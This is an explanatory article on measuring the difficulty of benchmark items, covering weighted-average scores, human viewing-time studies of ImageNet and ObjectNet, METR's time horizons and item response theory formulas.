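# Measuring the difficulty of benchmark items so that evaluation sets reflect real-world inputs

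## Why the mix of easy and hard items decides a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that researchers use to compare AI models. Each test case is an *item*, such as an image to classify, a question to answer, or a piece of software to repair. The usual *benchmark score* is the share of items that a model gets right. Developers use it to rank models and to check whether a model is improving during training. Because the score is an average over items, it depends on how many are easy and how many are hard. Whoever assembled the set determined that mix, deliberately or not.

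An item's *difficulty* is how likely test-takers are to fail it. Difficulty is always relative to a stated group of test-takers or a stated scale, since an item that most children fail may be easy for adults. A benchmark's *difficulty mix* is the share of its items at each level of difficulty. Real inputs, such as the questions people send to a chatbot in a week, also have a difficulty mix. The *target mix* is the one that evaluators want the score to represent. A benchmark with sound items and flawless marking can still give a misleading score if its difficulty mix differs from the target mix.

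### The score as a weighted average

Sort the items of a benchmark into levels of difficulty. Write w₁, w₂ and so on for the share of items at each level, and s₁, s₂ and so on for a model's success rate there. Then, with k levels,

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

A benchmark score is the average of a model's success rates at each difficulty, weighted by the benchmark's share of items at that difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same identity for a continuous scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), where each of n items has weight 1/n at its own difficulty. Replacing the benchmark's shares with those of a target mix, while keeping the success rates the same, gives the score under that mix.

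A benchmark might have 80 easy items and 20 hard ones. Model A gets 95% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones, which makes 76 + 8 = 84 correct answers. Model B gets 90% and 55%, which makes 72 + 11 = 83, so A leads by one point. If half the items were easy and half were hard, with the same accuracy on each kind, A would score 67.5% (the average of 95 and 40) and B would score 72.5% (the average of 90 and 55), so B would lead by five points.

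| Share of hard items | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 90% | A by 5 points |
| 20% | 84% | 83% | A by 1 point |
| 25% | 81.25% | 81.25% | tie |
| 50% | 67.5% | 72.5% | B by 5 points |
| 100% | 40% | 55% | B by 15 points |

The crossing point follows from the two gaps. A is 5 points better on easy items and B is 15 points better on hard ones, so if h is the share of hard items, A's lead in points is 5(1 − h) − 15h, or 5 − 20h. That reaches zero at h = 0.25. Anyone who prefers A on the strength of the 84% is therefore betting, perhaps without knowing it, that fewer than a quarter of the inputs that matter are hard. (The example treats the four success rates as exact. With only 100 items, a one-point lead is a single item and could easily be luck.)

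Changing the mix can reverse the ranking of two models only if one is ahead on easy items and the other on hard ones. If one model is ahead at every level of difficulty, the mix changes only the size of its lead. Sun and colleagues describe two models that perform similarly on easy questions but very differently on hard ones. A benchmark made mostly of easy questions would show them nearly tied, even though one would be clearly better for someone whose own questions are mostly hard.

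Outside worked examples, too, the mix of easy and hard items greatly affects the size of a score. In *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement*, the measurement specialist Benjamin Wright used the answers of 976 beginning law students to 48 reading questions from the American law school admission test. He split the questions into the 24 easiest and the 24 hardest. The same students averaged 17.16 correct answers (about 72%) on the easy half and 10.38 (about 43%) on the hard half.

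The mix of items has a smaller effect on the order of models. *AcuityBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, tests whether models can tell which of four levels of urgency a patient's case belongs to. It also reports results recomputed with equal weight for each level. Every model's accuracy fell, so the original set leaned towards the levels that models handle well, and some models moved by as many as three places in the ranking. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings that equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.82. The levels differ in urgency rather than difficulty, but the arithmetic is the same as in the two-model example.

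Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, ran 30 language models on 35,550 questions from six benchmarks and ranked them by a method that gives more credit for hard questions. The ranking mostly matched the one by plain accuracy (Kendall's tau was 0.85), and most of the changes were among models with similar accuracy. In one such pair, both now older models, GPT-4o had the higher accuracy but Gemini-1.5-Pro had the higher weighted score, because it had answered 5% more of the medium and hard questions correctly. A different mix of easy and hard questions is unlikely to lift a weak model over a strong one, but it can easily change the order of models with similar scores, which are usually the ones a buyer or laboratory has to choose between.

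A set can also be unbalanced in ways other than difficulty. The largest shift reported in *AcuityBench*, five places, came from leaving out one source of cases, PMR-Reddit. Putting a target's shares into the formula corrects for too few hard items, but not for hard items that come from the wrong places. It also assumes that a model's success rate on the benchmark's hard items would hold for hard inputs elsewhere.

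### Too easy compared with what?

Benchmark builders rarely sample items at random. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, an economic analysis of how benchmarks lose their usefulness, point out that designers choose items to get a range of difficulty, clear questions and verifiable answers. Quality control can also skew the mix. If several annotators must quickly agree on an image's label before it enters a dataset, images that people find hard to recognise tend to drop out. So there is no special reason to treat a finished benchmark's mix of easy and hard items as the right one. A critic who calls it too easy needs another mix to compare it with, and the literature contains three.

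One standard is the mix of inputs that a system meets in use. By this standard, the 80/20 benchmark has the right mix if one user request in five is hard, and is too hard if only one in ten is. The standard suits anyone who wants a score to predict how often a deployed system will succeed. It requires evidence from outside the benchmark, because studying the items alone can't show what users send. *AcuityBench* states that its overall accuracy describes the cases it released, not the population a deployed system would serve.

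Another standard is the full range of difficulty that people can handle. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, apply it to ImageNet and ObjectNet, two large photograph collections for testing object recognition. They flashed images on a screen and recorded the minimum viewing time, the shortest tested display time at which most people recognised the object. Images that people find easy accounted for slightly under 90% of what the two benchmarks measure, and Mayo and colleagues conclude that both seriously undersample hard images relative to human ability. Their paper opens with the complaint that models do worse in homes and on film than on benchmarks, but the experiment cannot show how often a camera in a home captures a hard image, because all 4,771 images analysed came from the two collections.

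The full range of difficulty is still useful in fields such as medicine or driving, where errors can cause serious harm and a rare hard case may matter more than many easy ones. Mayo and colleagues recommend deliberately adding harder images in such fields. An evaluator who does so is testing whether a model can match people wherever people succeed, rather than how often it will succeed in ordinary use.

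Finally, one can compare a benchmark's mix of items with an even spread over the difficulty scale, which gives each stretch of the scale equal weight. Sun and colleagues use this as their default when nobody knows the right target, based on a mathematical argument about neutrality, but they say that a known application mix should replace it. The 80/20 benchmark is too easy compared with an even split between its two levels.

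The same 100 items can be well balanced by one standard and badly skewed by another, even when everyone agrees on the facts about them. Two papers that both report "too few hard items" may therefore be describing different problems.

### Three meanings of "hard"

Every one of these comparisons needs a difficulty for each item, and here the word "hard" causes trouble of its own.

Difficulty can mean that people fail an item or need a long time for it. Esposito and Zhang rank items by the chance that a competent human expert gets them right on the first attempt. Mayo and colleagues use how long an image must be flashed for people to recognize it. *How hard can it be?* (2017), a study of 11,540 photographs, measures the time a person takes to decide whether an object of a given kind is present. All three measure human performance, but an expert's error, a glimpse that was too short and a slow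 search are different events.

"Hard" can also mean that AI models fail the item. Zhang and colleagues define a question as difficult if even competent models cannot solve it.

An item can also be called difficult because its content is complex. A photograph may be cluttered, a question may need many steps, or a program may run to thousands of lines. Researchers can turn such features into a *complexity index*, a difficulty score calculated from the item's content alone. Such an index is attractive because it takes little work to compute and can score items that nobody has tried yet.

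The three do not necessarily go together, so evaluators cannot simply use whichever is easiest to measure. Complexity is at best a cause of failure, and it takes experiments to show whether a given kind of complexity does cause failure, and in whom. *How hard can it be?* therefore treats complexity and failure separately. It lists clutter, the number of objects, their size and position, and how much other things hide them as factors that *could* affect search time, then checks each against the recorded times. Some plausible factors explain little. The ImageNet-X project had people label ImageNet pictures on 16 dimensions, such as pose and lighting, but according to Mayo and colleagues those labels do not account for how hard the pictures are for people to recognise.

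Difficulty for models can also differ from difficulty for people. ImageNet's pictures come from the web, while ObjectNet's come from people who photographed objects in their own homes, under controls designed to remove shortcuts that models rely on. ObjectNet is much harder than ImageNet according to difficulty scores computed from models, but Mayo and colleagues found the two about equally hard for people. They had cropped each picture around its object, which removes clutter, so the result applies to the look of the objects and perhaps not to whole scenes. Someone who used model failures to build a harder test for people would have picked ObjectNet and made the test almost no harder.

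Evaluators should choose a definition of difficulty that suits their target. They need human data to claim that a benchmark neglects what people can do, and model data to claim that it no longer separates the best models. Either kind of data might work for comparing a benchmark with real-world inputs, provided that evaluators measure difficulty the same way for both.

### The failure rate, and why it depends on who took the test

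The simplest difficulty score is the share of a group that fails the item. Educational testing has used this measure for more than a century, usually recording the share who succeed instead. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, trace the practice of trying items out to the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, who from 1905 built a scale to identify children in need of special schooling. They gave many small tasks to children, often only 8 to 15 of each age, and kept the tasks on which older and younger children differed.

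Others soon measured the difficulty of individual items. Clifford Woody gave arithmetic problems to about 900 pupils and ranked the problems by the percentage who solved them. *Woody's 1916 Rules for Test Construction* (1992), an extract from his writing, describes how he found large jumps in difficulty between neighbouring problems and wrote two or three problems of intermediate difficulty to fill each gap.

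It was clear by 1925 that the percentage of correct answers depends on who takes the test as well as on how hard the question is. That year, in *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests*, the psychologist Louis Thurstone analyzed results from 3,000 London schoolchildren. On one question, 39.1% of the seven-year-olds and 68.2% of the eight-year-olds answered correctly.

Thurstone placed each question at the point on the children's ability scale where the share of children above it equals the share who answer correctly. This question is hard for the seven-year-olds, at 0.28 standard deviations above their average, and easy for the eight-year-olds, at 0.47 below theirs. If the children in a group all pass a question or all fail it, it has no definite place on the scale, and we know only that it lies somewhere beyond the group's range.

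Engelhard recounts in *Thorndike, Thurstone, and Rasch* that three of the field's main theorists understood that the percentage of one group that answers an item correctly could not serve as a fixed measure of its difficulty. Edward Thorndike corrected for differences between groups' averages, and Thurstone also corrected for differences in their spread. Georg Rasch modelled each person's chance of success on each item. His approach grew into item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together.

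Difficulty estimates also depend on the test-takers when those are AI models. Zhang and colleagues estimated the difficulty of the same questions using several different pools of models. With the pool of large models, 58% of the questions came out as "overly easy". With the small and medium-sized pools, more than 30% came out as "impossible" in each case. When all sizes were pooled, fewer than 3% of questions fell at the extremes. A statement such as "a third of this benchmark is impossible" therefore describes the pool at least as much as the benchmark. It also goes out of date, because an item's failure rate falls as stronger models join the pool.

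The count is still useful. Hambleton and Jones (1993), in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, note that test builders relied on it for thousands of excellent tests, including all the important ones up to the end of the 1960s. They add that it works best when the people in the trial resemble the people who will take the test. For AI benchmarks, the trial models should likewise resemble the models being evaluated. Failure rates from small models are a reasonable guide for a developer choosing among small models, but a poor one for judging whether a benchmark is still hard for the strongest systems.

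## Experiments that time and test people

People's abilities change far more slowly than those of AI models, so experiments with people can give a difficulty scale that lasts. Some researchers limit how long people may look at an item and count the errors, while others let people work until they finish and record how long it took.

### Recognising objects in a flash

Mayo and colleagues ran the largest experiment with limited viewing time, starting with 5,000 photographs of 50 kinds of household object, such as bananas, padlocks and umbrellas. Half the photographs came from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet. The researchers cropped them because a viewer with only a fraction of a second can't look around, so an object near the edge would have seemed hard merely because of its position.

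Each trial began with a cross on the screen for half a second. The photograph then appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. People need about a quarter of a second to move their eyes to a new spot, so every display time except 10 seconds allows only one look. A scrambled pattern called a *mask* immediately replaced the photograph and stayed for half a second. The mask disrupts further visual processing of the image, so the display time limits how much the viewer can take in. The viewer then picked the object from a list of 50 names, so blind guessing succeeds 2% of the time. There was no time limit, and viewers were told to guess if unsure.

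Mayo and colleagues recruited 2,647 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs. Seven people saw each image at each of the six display times, which makes 42 answers per image, and no one was supposed to see the same image twice. The team discarded 229 images for faults such as wrong labels, bad crops and repeat viewings, which left 4,771 images and 200,382 answers.

Online participants used their own screens, and some monitors show a 17-millisecond flash for about twice that long. Mayo and colleagues therefore repeated part of the experiment in a laboratory with a fast monitor, where 12 people each saw 200 of the images at one of four display times. At 17 milliseconds, they were right only about half as often as the online group. With 10 seconds, they were right nearly every time, about 10% more often than the online group, who were probably more distracted.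 At the times in between, the two groups did about equally well. The online data are therefore least reliable for the easiest images, and they somewhat understate how well attentive people can do on the hardest ones.

### Turning answers into a difficulty score

With seven viewers at each display time, an image's *minimum viewing time* (MVT) is the shortest time at which at least four of them name the object correctly. Mayo and colleagues also use a finer *difficulty score*, which is the number of wrong answers out of all 42. Three invented images show how the two measures differ:

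| Correct answers out of 7 | 17 ms | 50 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms | 250 ms | 10 s | MVT | Errors out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 100 ms | 14 |
| Image B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 100 ms | 17 |
| Image C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 10 s | 35 |

Images A and B have the same MVT, but viewers made more errors on B. The error count uses every answer, while the MVT depends on the shortest display time at which at least four of the seven viewers answered correctly. With so few viewers, chance can easily change that time. If 60% of all people would recognise an image at a given display time, a random group of seven will fall short of four correct answers about 29% of the time. The MVT is therefore a rough guide to the difficulty of a single image, though these chance variations matter less in an average over thousands of images.

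Nobody recognises Image C in a quarter of a second and everybody does in ten seconds, yet it scores only 35. An image can score from 36 to 42 only if someone fails to recognise it in ten seconds, which almost never happened in the laboratory. A set of images that people can recognise will therefore have few images at the very top of the scale, even if its builders look carefully for hard ones. The scale also distinguishes easy images much more finely than hard ones. Five of the six display times are a quarter of a second or less, so an image that needs half a second and one that needs eight seconds get the same MVT.

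### Most of the images are easy for people

On this scale, both ImageNet and ObjectNet are heavily skewed towards easy images. Easy images account for nearly 90% of measured performance, though the exact share depends on where one draws the line between easy and hard. The two datasets have very similar mixes of difficulty even though their pictures come from different sources, so Mayo and colleagues conclude that changing how a dataset is gathered doesn't by itself add the missing hard images.

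They also ran a small check on COCO, a collection of more complex everyday scenes. In preliminary results for 340 images and 41 kinds of object, COCO leaned towards easy images, perhaps even more strongly. COCO and ImageNet both draw on pictures from the web, so this is weaker support than the same result from, say, security camera images would have been.

Mayo and colleagues chose images differently for ImageNet and ObjectNet, which weakens the comparison between the two. They took all 50 ImageNet validation images of each kind of object, but drew ObjectNet images at random and required the object to be centred and clear after cropping. That rule may have excluded some of ObjectNet's harder photographs, in which case the full collection would be harder for people than the experiment suggests.

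The discarded images matter less. People could not recognise some of the 229, and a few of these may have belonged at the hard end. But all 229 make up less than 5% of the original 5,000, so putting them back could not turn a mostly easy set into a balanced one.

The task was also easier than many real ones. The team cropped away the clutter and picked 50 kinds of object that are hard to confuse with each other. People would have more trouble with finer distinctions. To find out how often a phone, a car or a household robot captures a hard view, someone would have to run the same test on a sample of that device's images. Mayo and colleagues released the tools for this and put the price at hundreds of dollars for a few hundred images.

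### Models on the images that people find hard

An evaluator who has an MVT for each image can report a model's accuracy separately for each level of difficulty. Mayo and colleagues did this for dozens of models. The table shows five of them, with their accuracy on the images that people recognise in 17 milliseconds (easiest) and on those that take people 10 seconds (hardest).

| Model | ImageNet, easiest | ImageNet, hardest | ObjectNet, easiest | ObjectNet, hardest |
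|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.4% | 64.7% | 80.3% | 27.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 93.8% | 72.7% | 85.5% | 30.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 98.8% | 80.7% | 96.6% | 44.9% |
| SWSL-ResNeXt-101 | 96.9% | 85.5% | 94.0% | 57.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98.1% | 72.3% | 97.4% | 70.1% |

Every model does worse on the hardest images, while people in the laboratory stayed nearly perfect when given ten seconds. ViT-L/16 and CLIP ViT-L/14 are within a point of each other on ObjectNet's easiest images and 25 points apart on its hardest. Their overall ObjectNet scores, 78.1% and 85.8%, differ by only a third as much because hard images are a small part of the set.

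Mayo and colleagues were most interested in how far each model's accuracy falls from ImageNet to ObjectNet. For people, this gap is about zero. In most families of models, larger versions narrowed the gap on easy images but not on hard ones. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, the smallest and largest ResNets in the experiment, the gap shrank from 18 points to 8 on the easiest images but grew from 28 to 42 on the hardest. ResNet-152 got 31% of ObjectNet's hardest images right, compared with 21% for ResNet-18, but the gap still grew because accuracy on ImageNet's hardest images improved even more.

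CLIP, a family of models trained on pictures together with their captions, was the exception. The largest versions had almost no gap, and Mayo and colleagues call them the most human-like. But the comparison favors CLIP, because the team gave every other model extra training on ImageNet pictures of the 50 objects, which probably raised those models' ImageNet scores and so widened their gaps. CLIP ViT-L/14 and SWSL-ResNeXt-101 both average about 71% on the hardest images of the two collections.

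All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so their accuracies don't show how well current systems perform. The difficulty scores are still useful, because anyone can run a new model on the same 4,771 images and check whether accuracy still falls from easy images to hard ones.

### Letting people take as long as they need

Limited viewing can't measure the effort of searching a cluttered scene, because people have to move their eyes to search. The earlier visual-search study *How hard can it be?* measured this difficulty by recording response times on photographs that could contain many objects. Recording response times requires no mask or special monitor, but each response time combines the time spent finding the object, recognising it and deciding on an answer.

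The time a skilled person needs to finish a task is a natural measure of difficulty for tasks that may take hours, such as repairing a program. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, bases a widely cited measure of AI progress on this time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' relevant experience on average, and asks them to complete each task as fast as they can. They generally have the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

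For most of 2026, METR used a set of 228 tasks, ranging from jobs that take a person a second to projects that take more than 20 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that people typically made about four attempts at each task. METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

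### Reading off the 50% point

Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. In a research note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives a formula that amounts to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. The formula is a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for pass-or-fail data. It is plotted against the logarithm of time, so going from one minute to two minutes is as big a step as going from one hour to two hours.

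When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half. So h is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, which METR calls the model's *50% time horizon*. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

For a hypothetical model with a two-hour horizon and β = 1, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. The model's *80% time horizon* is therefore 30 minutes. If β were 2, success would drop more steeply with task length around the two-hour mark, and the 80% horizon would be one hour.

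A time horizon expresses a model's ability in the same units as task difficulty, which makes it easier to interpret than a percentage of items passed. It does not measure how long an AI works. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The latest measurements are in METR's report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones and found that some AI capabilities are still improving exponentially. In METR's earlier chart, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled about every four months. On the older tasks, Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's 50% horizon at 4 minutes,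 while METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which it added in February 2026, at about 12 hours.

METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the latest models. In January, METR (2026) pointed out that even its recently enlarged set had relatively few tasks that these models could not do. From May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. No task in that set was longer than 30 hours, so the set had a *coverage gap*, a range of difficulty with no items, at the level where the strongest models needed testing.

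### The choice of tasks still matters

In principle, a time horizon avoids the main weakness of an average score. Adding a hundred one-minute tasks to a benchmark would raise almost any model's average but would not necessarily change its time horizon, because the curve already accounts for each task's length.

In practice, the horizon still depends on which tasks are in the set. METR considers this the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. It recomputed the horizons without the 34 publicly available tasks. Most models' horizons moved by 5–10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6, then the strongest model on this measure, fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the fall came from a few tasks about optimising AI systems, work that Opus 4.6 is especially good at.

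The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR moved to its enlarged task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 days, although the method was the same.

Failures on very short tasks can raise a model's estimated 50% horizon. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, which makes the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve can cross the 50% line at a longer task. METR tested this by counting every Opus 4.6 attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a pass. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

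### How well human time predicts difficulty for AI

The time a task takes people is a useful measure of its difficulty for AI only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of 26 models, then compared those estimates with the human times.

Human time and difficulty for AI agree well over the whole range, but the relationship is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is, on average, barely harder for AI than one that takes 3. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Choosing tasks evenly by human time within the flat stretch would also not give an even spread of difficulty for AI. The strongest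 models are now far beyond that stretch, but Nguyen and Fithian warn that there could be other flat stretches among longer tasks.

Tasks of the same length also differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task ended the same way. If human time alone determined the chance of success, the figure would have been about 60%. Much of a task's difficulty for a particular model therefore depends on something other than its length.

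Human time also predicts AI success less well outside software. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found only a low correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks, and another group found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of paid work. An evaluator in a new field would have to check the relationship before relying on it.

### Errors in the human times

The human times are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of its expert estimates fall within a factor of 4. If a single attempt at a task took two hours, the task's true length might be anywhere from 40 minutes to six hours.

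The longest recorded times are probably too long on average, since some tasks will be among the longest only because the people who tried them happened to be slow. METR's attempt to correct for errors in the human times suggests that doing so could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but the result is consistent with any reduction from zero to 60%.

METR's averages also leave out people who failed. If four people try a task, one finishes in an hour and three give up, the task counts as a one-hour task. It looks no harder than one that all four complete in an hour, although in the ordinary sense it is much harder. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the horizons rose by 28–47%. Correcting for overlong times lowers the horizons, so the published ones could be too high or too low.

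The estimated rate of progress is more reliable. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes all human times too long by the same factor raises every model's horizon by that factor but does not change the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would change it. Such an error could arise if METR found more skilled people for its harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

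### Self-contained tasks and people without context

The people METR times start each task without prior context. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified so that they are fair to both people and AI, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with a project. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project would probably be quicker, so a horizon of eight hours does not mean that an AI can replace a full day of an experienced employee's work.

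METR also counts a task as long only if its parts depend on each other, as in finding faults in a complex system where each repair reveals new problems. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one.

Scoring narrows the choice of tasks further, because a program has to be able to check the result. METR calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real paid work. In its studies, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their measured performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. So even if the human times are accurate, these tasks aren't a sample of what people would ask an AI agent to do.

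The November report added some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A benchmark that included only automatically checked tasks would miss both weaknesses, even if the tasks ranged in length from one minute to 30 hours.

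## Statistical models fitted to many AI models' answers

Timing experts is slow and expensive, and human time explains only part of what makes a task hard for AI. Benchmark runs provide direct evidence of difficulty for AI because they record which models got which items right. A *response table* has a row for each model and a column for each item, with a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each wrong one.

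An item's failure rate, the share of zeros in its column, depends on which AI models are in the table as well as on the item's difficulty. To correct for this, item response theory (IRT) gives each AI model an *ability* and each item a difficulty on the same scale, using the values that best fit all the ones and zeros.

### The one-parameter formula

In the simplest version, which goes back to Georg Rasch, an item has only one number, its difficulty:

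P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, where e is about 2.718. The chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, and is 50% when they are equal. An AI model of ability 1 has a 73% chance of success on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2.

METR's time-horizon formula is this curve with an adjustable steepness, if difficulty is the logarithm of the time a person needs and ability is the logarithm of the AI model's time horizon. METR gets each task's difficulty from these human times, while IRT estimates it from the AI models' answers.

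Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, shows that when two AI models attempt the same item, the ratio of their odds of success doesn't depend on the item's difficulty. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For example, at difficulty 0, an AI model of ability 1 has a 73% chance of success and one of ability 0 has a 50% chance. At difficulty 2, their chances are 27% and 12%. In both cases the stronger model's odds are 2.7 times the weaker one's. If the formula fits, evaluators can therefore compare two AI models using easy items or hard ones and expect the same answer, apart from random variation.

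Under this formula, two items with the same failure rate can differ in difficulty if different AI models tried them. Suppose that models of ability −1 tried one item, models of ability +1 tried another, and half of each group failed. A 50% success rate means that difficulty equals ability, so the items have difficulties of −1 and +1. A model of ability 0 would have a 73% chance of answering the first item correctly and a 27% chance of answering the second correctly.

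Something similar happens with real benchmarks. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and MMLU-Pro is a later version meant to be harder. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports failure rates for 567 MMLU questions, using 66 models from before November 2023, and for 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, using 72 models from after June 2024. Many of the MMLU-Pro questions look very easy, but the paper warns that the two sets of failure rates are not comparable because different models took the two tests.

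IRT can correct for this only if the two groups have some AI models or items in common. Otherwise, their answers do not show whether one group is stronger.

### Discrimination and guessing

The one-parameter formula treats every item as equally good at telling strong AI models from weak ones. In practice, some items separate them sharply and others hardly at all. The two-parameter formula therefore gives each item a *discrimination*, which multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty:

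P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

With a discrimination of 2, the AI model of ability 1 has an 88% chance of answering correctly at difficulty 0 and a 12% chance at difficulty 2, compared with 73% and 27% with a discrimination of 1.

On multiple-choice items even a very weak model is sometimes right by luck. The three-parameter formula adds a *guessing* value, a floor below which the chance of success does not fall:

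P(correct) = guessing + (1 − guessing) × (the two-parameter formula)

Stanford AIMS Lab suggests a floor of about 0.25 for an item with four options if weak models pick at random. The table shows the effect of each addition for an AI model of ability 1.

| Item | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination 1, no guessing | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Discrimination 2, no guessing | 88% | 50% | 12% |
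| Discrimination 1, guessing 0.25 | 80% | 62.5% | 45% |

When the formula includes guessing, an item's difficulty is the ability at which the chance of success is halfway between the guessing floor and 100%, rather than the ability at which it is 50%.

Discrimination complicates the idea of a difficulty mix, because which of two items is harder can depend on the model attempting them. Suppose item X has difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, and item Y has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 0.5. An AI model of ability 1 has an 88% chance on X and a 56% chance on Y, so Y is harder for it, as the difficulties suggest. A model of ability −1 has a 12% chance on X and a 32% chance on Y, so X is harder for it. Sorting a benchmark into easy and hard items by the difficulty number alone ignores this. The reversal can't happen under the one-parameter formula, which is one reason some specialists prefer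 that formula even when the two-parameter one fits better.

### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

If the models' abilities were known, finding an item's difficulty would be simple. Suppose three AI models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and two of them solve a new item. Under the one-parameter formula, the best estimate is the difficulty at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. A difficulty of 0 gives the models chances of 27%, 50% and 73%, or 1.5 expected correct answers, so the item must be easier than that. A difficulty of −0.8 gives 45%, 69% and 86%, or 2.0 expected correct answers, so the estimate is about −0.8.

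If all three models had solved the item, no difficulty value would fit best, because a lower value would always fit slightly better. Thurstone had the same problem with questions that a whole class passed or failed. Analysts either drop such items or add an assumption that keeps the estimate finite.

Abilities can be found in the same way if the difficulties are known. When neither is known, Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, start from rough values and alternate between updating the abilities with the item parameters fixed and updating the item parameters with the abilities fixed, until the estimates stop changing. If each item has its own discrimination, this process may stop at a solution that isn't the best one. According to Briggs, in *Item Parameter Estimation via MMLE/EM*, joint estimation also tends to exaggerate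 the discriminations. A common alternative is to average over an assumed population of abilities instead of estimating each ability at this stage.

Difficulty estimates improve slowly as more AI models are added to the table. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, halving the error took about four times as many different models. Asking the same model again makes its results less noisy but does not increase the number of different models.

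If two AI models answer the same items and get the same number right, the one-parameter formula gives them the same ability, whichever items they got right. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore argues that people who report accuracy as a measure of ability are assuming, usually without checking, that this formula holds. The two-parameter formula gives more credit for correct answers to items with high discrimination, so it can give different abilities to two AI models with equal accuracy.

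The practical importance of this is less clear. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, fitted the three-parameter formula to thousands of language models' answers on five benchmarks. Ranking the models by ability instead of accuracy moved between 23% and 31% of them by more than ten places, but ten places is a small change in a ranking of more than 3,000 models.

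### Why the zero and the unit are conventions

Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predicted chances of success don't change either. The answers therefore don't determine the scale's zero point. Under the two-parameter formula they don't determine its unit either, because doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations leaves every prediction the same. The one-parameter formula fixes the unit by setting every discrimination to 1.

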